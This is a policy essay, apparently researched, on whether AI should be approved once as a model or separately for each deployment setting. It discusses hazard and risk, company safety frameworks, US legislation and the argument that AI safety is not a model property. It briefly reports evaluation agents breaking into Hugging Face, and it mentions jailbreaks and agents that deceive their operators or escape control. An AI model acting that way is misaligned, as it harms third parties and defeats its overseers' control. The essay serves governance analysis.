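# Approving AI by model and by setting: whether a safe model also needs permission for each place it is used

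## Models, settings and what an approval decides

Approving an artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding that someone may use it. Governments, companies that build AI and organisations that buy it all make such decisions. They can test the trained AI once against a standard and then let people use it anywhere, assess each place of use separately, or require both. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of their day, because one model can be used in many unrelated products at the same time.

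Suppose a company trains one model and it is used in three places. In a public chat app, it answers questions from strangers. In a hospital, it drafts drug orders, which a doctor signs and a pharmacist checks. In a water plant, it reads the sensors and proposes valve changes, including changes to the valve that feeds chlorine into the supply, and an operator accepts or rejects each proposal. The trained model is identical in all three places, but the users, the tasks and the human checks on its output differ.

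### Model, system and setting

The *model* is the trained AI itself, before anyone builds it into a product or gives it tools. For today's neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workable definition, in which the model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and its architecture, which specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. The *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, data access and safeguards, plus an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The EU AI Act makes much the same distinction. The European Commission accordingly regards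 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks largely on its own, as typically a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

A system's *setting* is the place where it runs, the task it does, the people who use it and the controls around it. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use there, and the *developer* is the organisation that trained the model. The hospital and the water company are deployers, while the chat app's deployer may well be the model's developer.

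Where the model ends and the surrounding system begins determines which changes reopen which approval. Sun and colleagues count the hospital's standing instructions to the model, and the drug database the model consults, as part of the system. If the hospital changed either one, an approval of the model would survive, but an approval of the hospital's system might not. A supplier might instead train the model further on the hospital's past orders and attach the result as an "adapter", a small extra set of trained parameters. By the same test, the adapter is part of the model, so the hospital would no longer be running the model that was approved. A filter that screens the outputs can belong to the model or to the system, depending on whether it has trained parameters of its own. No definition can settle how much further training should void an approval, because that is a policy question.

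Everyday usage is looser than this. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in the literature and 43 of "AI model", and found that developers also use the labels inconsistently. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and "System Cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering. Readers of a test result for a "model" therefore need to check whether the filters were on during the test.

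Courts and regulators have also faced the distinction between a model and the service built on it. In China, as Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat of producing obscene material, and located the fault in the system they had built rather than in the underlying model. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data behind the model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the model may have retained whatever it had learned from the data.

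Deployers also get models in different ways. Under *restricted release*, a developer makes a model, or its most dangerous functions, available only to chosen users. The *open-weight model* is at the other extreme, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. A developer that runs a model on its own computers for the water company can know that the company is a customer, but may never learn that the company is using the model if it has published the parameters.

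### Hazard and risk

Regulators of physical products distinguish between *hazard* and *risk*, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. The risk lexicon of the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Ireland's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of water on the floor of a room, which is a slipping hazard. If someone closes the room off with a barrier, the hazard remains but the risk becomes minimal.

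The model in the example has a hazard of this kind, because it occasionally states a wrong number fluently and with no sign of doubt. A tester can discover this in a laboratory and measure how often it happens, without knowing whether the model will be used in a hospital or a water plant. According to OPSS, however, a risk analysis has to identify the hazardous event, its consequence, the population at risk, the risk per unit of exposure and the level of exposure. A model that has not been deployed has no population at risk and no level of exposure, so the analysis can't be completed until somebody names a setting.

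Some invented figures show how much hangs on them. Let the model get one number in every thousand wrong, everywhere.

| | Chat app | Hospital | Water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers the model produces | 1,000,000 a day | 500 a day | 20 a day |
| Wrong numbers | 1,000 a day | one every 2 days | one every 50 days |
| Share that human or automatic checks catch | none | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong numbers that get through | 1,000 a day | one every 40 days | one every 5,000 days (about 14 years) |
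| Who bears the harm | the person who asked, mostly trivially | one patient | possibly everyone on the supply |

The hazard is the same across the row by construction, but the risks have almost nothing in common, and it is not obvious which is worst. The app makes constant, mostly harmless errors, while an error at the plant happens about once a decade but could affect a whole town. A better pharmacist or a mechanical limit on the valve would change the outcome without changing the model.

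This arithmetic assumes that the error rate is the same in every setting, but a real model may well do worse on valve positions than on the questions its testers chose. It also assumes that the checks fail independently of the model. Engineers use the term *common mode failure* when two parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. A pharmacist who looks up the dose with the same model would be exposed to such failures and would catch far fewer than 95 errors in 100.

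The right controls vary with the setting as well. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, compare the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its builders need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the robot mostly endangers the workers who service it, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near.

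For some hazards, the public app is riskier than the water plant. Suppose the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The plant has a few operators, whom the company has vetted and who ask about valves. The app has millions of anonymous users, and one with bad intentions is enough. Exposure to this kind of misuse depends on who can use the model rather than on what machinery it can control.

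For some hazards, the details of the setting matter less. The Irish guide always counts exposure to airborne asbestos fibres as high risk, because a single exposure may cause a fatal lung disease. Someone still has to be exposed, but when one exposure could be enough, a regulator can decide a good deal from the hazard alone. Some of the disagreement over AI is about whether any model's abilities are hazardous in this way.

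*Why a tiger is a hazard but not necessarily a risk*, from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), acknowledges that "hazard" and "risk" have no standardised definition and that disciplines use them differently. *The Risk versus Hazard Debate*, a paper on health and safety regulation in the UK and the EU, finds that policymakers still confuse them. Among safety engineers, McDermid and colleagues define a hazard as a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump, which can't be described without mentioning the pump. The wider OPSS sense is more useful for the question of approval, because a hazard can belong to a model only in that sense.

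### Forms of permission

Permission comes in several strengths, which differ in who does the checking and when.

Under *approval before use*, nobody may start until an authority has agreed. For example, a learner driver may not drive alone before passing an examiner's test. Under *self-certification*, the supplier checks its own product and vouches for the result. A toy maker in the European Union can often do its own testing against the published standard, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the box. Under *notification*, the person tells the authority and then goes ahead. Someone opening a café in Britain has to register it with the local council, which cannot refuse but may inspect the café later.

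*Liability after the fact* involves no prior check. If a toaster sets fire to a kitchen, the owner can claim compensation. According to OPSS, product liability can reach manufacturers, processors, distributors and sellers, and it extends to products that contain AI. The grounds for a claim include negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, where the injured person need not prove carelessness. This is permission only in a loose sense, since people can proceed without approval and the prospect of paying for damage is meant to make them careful. It works less well where the damage could exceed what the responsible company can pay.

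Any of these forms can apply to a model or to a setting. A *model standard* is a requirement that a model or its developer must meet wherever the model is used. A *setting approval* is permission to run a particular system in a particular setting or class of settings. A government could let the developer certify its own model, require the hospital to get approval before using it, accept a notification from the water company and leave the chat app to the courts. Two people who favour "licensing AI" may therefore want different things. *Layered approval* is a regime in which the law requires both a model standard and a setting approval. Proposals for it tend to concern *sensitive sites*, which are settings where one failure can cause grave harm, such as a reactor, a hospital, a pathogen laboratory or a military network.

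### Safety cases, envelopes and thresholds

Approvals in high-hazard industries often rest on a *safety case*, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. Developers do much of the analysis because they can see the design, and scrutiny is generally more independent when the potential for harm is greater.

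For the hospital, the top claim might be that on adult wards where a pharmacist checks every order, harmful doses are no more common with the system than when doctors work without it. The sub-claims would be supported by trials on past orders, records of what the pharmacists caught, and an analysis of what happens when the drug database is out of date. If the hospital removes the pharmacist, the argument no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed.

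An approval's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions under which it holds. Makers of self-driving cars use a version called the operational design domain, which covers conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather. The hospital's envelope might list the adult wards, the permitted drugs, the version of the model and the pharmacist. A children's ward would lie outside it, which means that nobody has yet made the argument that the system is safe for children, not that it has been shown to be unsafe for them.

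A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework, which McDermid and colleagues review, defines its own as "thresholds at which models may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation". One example is the ability to help people without expertise develop a known biological threat. Bengio and colleagues define a *risk threshold* as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks. A tester can check a capability threshold on the model alone, without knowing where it will be used. To check a risk threshold, the tester also has to know, or at least assume, the population, exposure and controls of an actual use. Developers who set thresholds on capability are therefore using something they can measure early as a proxy for risk.

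### The questions in dispute

The disagreement comes down to three questions. Is it enough for a model to meet a safety standard, or does a safe model also need permission for each place it is used? If a sensitive site needs a second check, what does that check examine that the check on the model could not? And how far can controls on hazardous products, such as explosives, medicines and pesticides, guide controls on AI, given that AI models, unlike these products, can be copied by downloading them?

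Some people would apply the standard to the model itself because they think it keeps its dangerous abilities wherever it is used. Others would judge each use, agreeing with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Supporters of layered approval think the two checks find different faults and that a sensitive site needs both. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, makes the more modest claim that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or the context of deployment. Someone could accept this claim about where safeguards work best and still doubt that either level needs a permit.

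## The case for setting standards on the model

People who would put the standard on the model first point out that there are far fewer developers than deployers to oversee. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers all twelve developers that had by then published a policy for managing severe risks. Anyone who pays for a subscription can become a deployer, and a government would struggle even to list them. A small inspectorate could get to know a dozen companies well, but it couldn't visit every hospital in a large country, let alone every water plant and office.

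Faults in a model also repeat. If the model from the earlier example misreads a drug abbreviation, it will tend to do so in every hospital that uses it. The developer can correct the fault once, while hospital inspectors would have to discover it again and again, each time knowing less about the model than the developer does. The claim is only that an hour of inspection achieves more at the developer than at a hospital, and settings may still matter a great deal.

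### Harms without a deployer

A permit for a place of use presupposes that somebody has chosen a place. Some of the worst scenarios don't involve such a choice.

Theft is the clearest case in which permits for each setting fail. A model's *weights* are its trained parameters, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief won't apply for a permit, so the only useful safeguard is the developer's own security. According to METR, eleven of the twelve companies commit to protecting their weights. Permits also fail against malicious users of the public chat app, because they will not declare their purpose.

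The model may also do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No deployer was using the agents. One could fairly reply that the laboratory is itself a setting and should need approval, but the regulator would then be inspecting the developer again.

Open-weight models strengthen the argument, because anyone who downloads one can run it unobserved, remove its filters or train away its refusals. A check is therefore practical only before publication, and it has to consider what the model can do without its safeguards. The check only helps if the law applies to the developer. A strict check in one country doesn't stop a company from publishing a comparable model in another.

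Some tests are also beyond the organizations that use a model. A hospital can compare the model's draft orders with its pharmacists' records, but it can't find out whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. According to METR, Anthropic examined this for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how far access to the model helped novices, testing how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. Such tests need specialists, and often a version of the model without its usual refusals, which developers rarely give to customers. The expertise needed also varies by subject. A Senate aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might know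 more about agents that deceive their operators.

### How a capability gate works

Most of the companies put these arguments into practice with a *capability gate*, a procedure in which a model's capabilities determine what the developer must do before going further.

A risk analysis of a model alone begins with a threat scenario, which stands in for the missing setting by supplying an assumed user, aim and harm. Meta's framework, for example, describes a small group of people with low or moderate skill who use a model to complete complex laboratory work and produce a known biological weapon. The most common scenarios in METR's comparison concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

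The developer then sets its capability threshold at the point where the scenario becomes realistic. Nine of the twelve policies contain such thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because each new model would add only a little to a baseline of whatever is available today, including rival models. The industry as a whole could then reach dangerous capabilities in small steps without any company crossing its threshold.

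Testers then have to get the best performance they can from the model, because a model that fails a test with poor instructions may pass it with better tools. Only seven companies commit to doing this. Nine say when or how often they will test, usually during training and before and after deployment.

If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, and others restrict what users can get from the model, for instance by limiting access or blocking certain requests. All twelve policies include the second kind.

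The last step is the decision to release the model or hold it back, and fewer companies make commitments about it. Nine companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is on neither list. A policy that promises safeguards without specifying what happens if they are missing can hardly block a release. These counts date from December 2025, and at least one of the policies has changed considerably since then.

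### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI went through two levels of this kind of gate in seven months. In its Preparedness Framework, "High" covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and "Critical" covers those that create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, version 2 of the framework rates a model High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

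The requirements for the two levels also apply at different times. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have security controls during development. METR notes that for a Critical model, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. It was the company's first launch at that level, and OpenAI presented the label as a precaution. Because of the label, the model came with extra safeguards, such as monitoring for malicious use and a scheme for vetting security professionals who wanted fuller access.

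The Critical level also affected work before release. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, and it paused internal work that did not meet strengthened controls. It confirmed the classification on 1 September and began the rollout two days later, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The August pause is the part of this history that best supports the model-level view. A threshold changed what OpenAI did while the model had no customers, when a system of permits for hospitals and water plants would not have applied. But a Critical rating did not prevent release within days. OpenAI had written the threshold, decided that the model met it, and judged that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could see the result but would have had great difficulty checking any of those three steps.

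### Companies that write their own thresholds

The model-level view has to answer this objection, which has decent evidence behind it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of the 780 ratings includes a score, quotations and reasons.

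Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall has little to do with technical limits. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 39%, which suggests that the methods themselves may be immature.

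All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable definition. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they hadn't already listed. For important decisions such as pausing development, companies usually wrote that they "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate". Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

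These scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues rated documents, which may differ from what a company does in practice, and they mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark also follows an earlier proposal whose lead author co-wrote the study, so readers who think nuclear power is the wrong comparison will give the percentages less weight. These limits don't undermine the finding about vague wording, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

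Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, has since dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which is perhaps more telling than any score. The change came in Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR still counts Anthropic among the companies with halting conditions, based on the older version.

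The company's reasoning is understandable, since a developer that stops alone loses ground and someone else may build the dangerous model anyway. But this makes a voluntary gate weakest when several companies are close together and in a hurry, which is the situation people want one for. Stelling and colleagues also note that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own.

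Defenders of the model standard reply that this is an argument against letting companies write it. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. A rule that binds all US competitors would remove much of Anthropic's reason for weakening its pledge, although it would not cover foreign competitors.

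### State laws on developers

American states have partly adopted this approach. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires more specific commitments, because companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers.

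New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute on frontier safety. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence if someone later sued over an injury.

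### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Rep. Trahan's office's summary of the July text, a developer's duties would increase with its size. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when deploying it. A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and an annual independent audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would have to retain an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department and able to see unredacted records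 at any time.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the verifiers concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifiers would have 72 hours to report that conclusion to the Secretary. An incident would count as catastrophic if it involved at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and the model materially contributed to it through weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or escape from control. A provisional suspension order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

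*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a "duty of care" that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September, the two main negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were saying that the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

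John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said he was working on an AI bill too. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had no part in those negotiations and published her own six-point framework on 7 October. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write the standards, including those for open-source models. Roll Call notes that the framework contains no legislative text.

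Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a draft bill, according to a Politico report of 16 October relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft's threshold for catastrophe is similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the House bill.

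| | Who checks the developer | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Annual auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards |
| Senate draft (September) | The Secretary of Commerce, by demanding proof of reasonable care | The federal government |
| Cantwell's framework (October) | Government and outside testers continuously, with independent audits | Undecided |
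| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, at the department's request |

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, and the House bill is already changing. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

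A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz has expressed hope for common ground on catastrophic risk. But as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas of a final law or on whether it should override the states, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Donald Trump, who has encouraged companies to police themselves, would still be president when any bill passed.

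Such a law would help most with the parts of the problem of self-written thresholds that other industries already know how to handle. An outside auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, and a legal minimum would stop the company from deleting an awkward commitment. Deciding how much risk to allow is harder. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark for its verifiers is mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it is hard to see how two verifiers would reliably agree on whether a model meets it. If no company has managed to define its own tolerance for risk properly, the government would have to supply the definition, and the only figure Rep. Trahan's office describes for it is the size of the catastrophe. Who pays the verifiers could also affect their independence. The bill's drafters seem to have seen this danger, since they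 would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

The FRONTIER Act also falls well short of requiring approval before use. A developer could publish its report on launch day, and the Secretary could intervene only when catastrophe was imminent. Even the July text, which would have taken so much power from the states, left them free to regulate the organisations and people who use AI. A state could have required the hospital in the earlier example to get permission for its drug-order system, while the federal government regulated the model's developer.

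## The case for judging each use and setting

A state that required the hospital to apply for permission would be assuming that nobody can call an AI safe or unsafe without knowing how people will use it. Computer scientists who study misuse and safety engineers have reached this idea separately. The computer scientists argue that a model's inputs contain too little information to show whether it is helping a criminal. The engineers, whose field developed around aircraft and weapons, argue that nobody can analyse a hazard without looking at the machine's surroundings. Only the engineers' argument leads directly to a permit for each place of use.

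### An innocent email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the misuse argument in March 2024 in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the reader into giving away a password or installing harmful software. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model because they can ask for a persuasive email and add the link afterwards.

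A phisher's request looks innocent, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, including marketing and office reminders. Developers may learn to prevent *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, but the phisher doesn't need one. Better training can't solve this problem because the model never receives the information it would need to tell the phisher's request from an ordinary one.

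Narayanan and Kapoor extend the example to a whole attack in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The attacker uses AI to scan social media, pick out employees who have posted personal details, write to each of them and exploit the passwords they give away. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's software. A developer could try to help the model judge the user's intentions by giving it more context, such as access to the user's personal data. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would create a new target for data theft and break the security principle that a program should have only the access it needs.

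AI agents weaken the argument a little. When an agent carries out the whole attack in one session, the whole plan is visible in that session, so the developer has a better chance of training the agent to refuse. But a careful attacker can divide the work among several sessions or models.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to disinformation and biological weapons. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped would be to have it refuse all bioengineering questions. They add that the information is on the internet anyway, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. This last point is about the world outside the model, not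 the context available to it, and progress in AI could overturn it, because a model that could coach a novice through the laboratory work would remove some of the difficulty.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, for example, protect against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They would still test models, but to find out what attackers can newly do, so that defenders learn of it early. They think it is pointless to ask whether someone could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They would also have outsiders lead this work, because a developer that discovered a dangerous use it couldn't prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

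This does not support requiring permits, since a phisher would ignore the requirement. The closest the 2024 essay comes to a rule is a duty on anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A host can review hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has already happened, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. The developer of a closed model is often also its host, so the developer can be responsible for defences outside the model. The duty would not help against attackers who run open-weight models themselves.

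### Exceptions and limits

The essay's title, *AI safety is not a model property*, is more absolute than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, are wrong however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. A developer can prevent such images only by blocking all nudity. Many developers do, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a worthwhile trade-off, but they don't think the same of a ban on writing emails.

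The correction makes the wider dispute partly about whether a refusal prevents enough harm to justify the legitimate uses it blocks. A model that lacks context can't refuse only the harmful requests, but a developer can still make it refuse a whole category, which may be worthwhile if few legitimate uses are blocked or if the harm is extreme. Someone who favours model standards could say that refusing detailed help with dangerous pathogens meets both conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that this would block too much ordinary biology. The two sides would then be arguing about where to draw a line rather than about whether safety can belong to a model at all.

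The essay is mainly about misuse. It says its argument also applies to accidents and bias, though less strongly, but it doesn't analyse those cases fully. It also says that studying the model itself makes sense when people rely on a flawed model for legal or medical advice. The wrong doses in the hospital example are closer to bad medical advice than to phishing, so the essay gives little direct support to a hospital permit.

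### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineering adds support for judging each use and setting. McDermid and colleagues use *upstream safety* for work on what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it, such as whether it can explain how to make a bomb or evade human control. *Downstream safety* is the older practice of analysing a product where it will operate. Their comparison of the same robot in a care home and a factory is downstream work.

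Downstream analysis starts with a hazard in a particular place and works back to the faults that could combine to cause it. Engineers also work forward from each component's known failures to their effects. They then change the design so that no single failure can cause the hazard. A harmful dose in the hospital requires three failures, and two of them, the doctor's and the pharmacist's, depend on the hospital rather than the model.

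Engineers have tried to certify components without knowing their use, and McDermid and colleagues report that it is difficult. Some standards, including one for cars, allow a "safety element out of context", a component that its maker analyses independently of any particular use. One of them advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for electric vehicles. The motor could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and cars can combine these arrangements in several ways. The effect of a failure depends on the arrangement. If the only motor on an axle cuts out, the car loses power evenly, but if one of two wheel motors cuts out, the other may pull the car to one side. The analysis has to cover every arrangement, which makes it more complex than analysing one actual car. The motor has only a few plausible arrangements, but nobody could list all the uses of a general-purpose model.

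The setting also determines how to read a test score. Safety engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while McDermid and colleagues cite tests in which jailbreaks have success rates in the tens of per cent. That jailbreak rate would be alarming in the public chat app but might hardly matter in the water plant, where few people can use the model.

McDermid and colleagues still want the upstream tests, because engineers could learn from them which kinds of failure to look for. For instance, a tester can discover, without knowing the use, that a model may do badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. An engineer working on a self-driving car would then ask whether the change from French to German roads could cause a dangerous manoeuvre, by checking whether the signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether the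 signs are large enough to detect at the same distance.

### A certificate for each deployment

One proposal would turn this approach into a formal permit. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that existing laws, standards and audits produce documents about an AI system but never a definite answer on whether it may be used in a particular hospital for a particular clinical function. His AI Deployment Authorisation Score, published as a preprint in January 2026, is meant to provide that answer.

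Each deployment, rather than each model, receives five scores from 0 to 100, each with a range of uncertainty. A deployment consists of the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human oversight, the technical controls and the intended use. The assessment also depends on the country's rules. The figures below, for the hospital's drug-order system, are invented.

| Dimension | What it covers | Threshold | Score (range) |
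|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | 80 | 88 (83–92) |
| Alignment | Fit with human goals, professional norms and rules | 75 | 85 (80–89) |
| Externality | Effects on third parties, such as discrimination or lost jobs | 60 | 72 (65–79) |
| Control | Reliability of human override and shutdown | 80 | 84 (76–90) |
| Auditability | Completeness of logs and records | 70 | 90 (86–94) |

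By default, every score must reach its own threshold, so good records can't make up for a weak off switch. Where human safety is at stake, the bottom of each range must also reach the threshold. The hospital's system would therefore fail on control, because 76 is below 80. The same scores would pass in a less dangerous field. The possible outcomes are approval, refusal, and approval with conditions such as a compulsory human veto.

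An approved deployment would get a digitally signed certificate stating its scope, conditions and expiry date. Regulators could revoke it after a serious incident or if the system changed beyond what they had approved. Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme first, in 2026 and 2027, by refusing to cover uncertified systems in places such as hospitals and power grids, and expects governments to write it into law after that.

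The score is untested, as Saparning reports no pilot, trial or scoring of a real system, and some of the basic design is unfinished. He defines risk and externality as amounts of harm, yet a deployment needs high scores on both to pass. He presumably means to reverse those two scales, but he doesn't explain how, or how an assessor would turn something like lost jobs into a number. His formula also compares the lowest of the five scores with the whole set of thresholds. Taken literally, it would compare the hospital's externality score of 72 with the 80 required for control, and reject the system for the wrong reason.

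The safeguards against cheating are only partly convincing. The scheme would record a cryptographic fingerprint of every piece of evidence, so that any later change could be detected. But an audit that was false when it was filed would still have a valid fingerprint. Saparning also presents the scheme as a commercial opportunity, with "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" for whoever controls the certificates. A certifier that earns more by issuing more certificates has a reason to be too lenient.

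### Safe models in careless organisations

The case for approving AI by setting is most convincing for accidents and everyday harms. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, describes social media recommendation systems that hold users' attention, as their builders intended, and spread misinformation and polarisation as a result. A test of whether such a system works as designed would miss these harms, because they come from the platform's objective.

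His other example is less clear-cut. A hiring tool ranked candidates lower if they had attended women's colleges, because it had learned from a company's past decisions. Terren attributes the harm partly to the lack of oversight where the employer used the tool. But the bias was already in the trained model, and a tester could have found it by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the college.

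Terren would have regulators assess the organisation deploying the system, including its incentives, its ability to manage the system, how people can challenge its decisions and how it monitors effects over time. He notes that the EU AI Act puts a multinational with lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform that can barely supervise a tool it bought. A model could perform identically for both companies and still do more damage at the recruitment platform, because nobody there would notice its mistakes.

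### Harms that leave the setting

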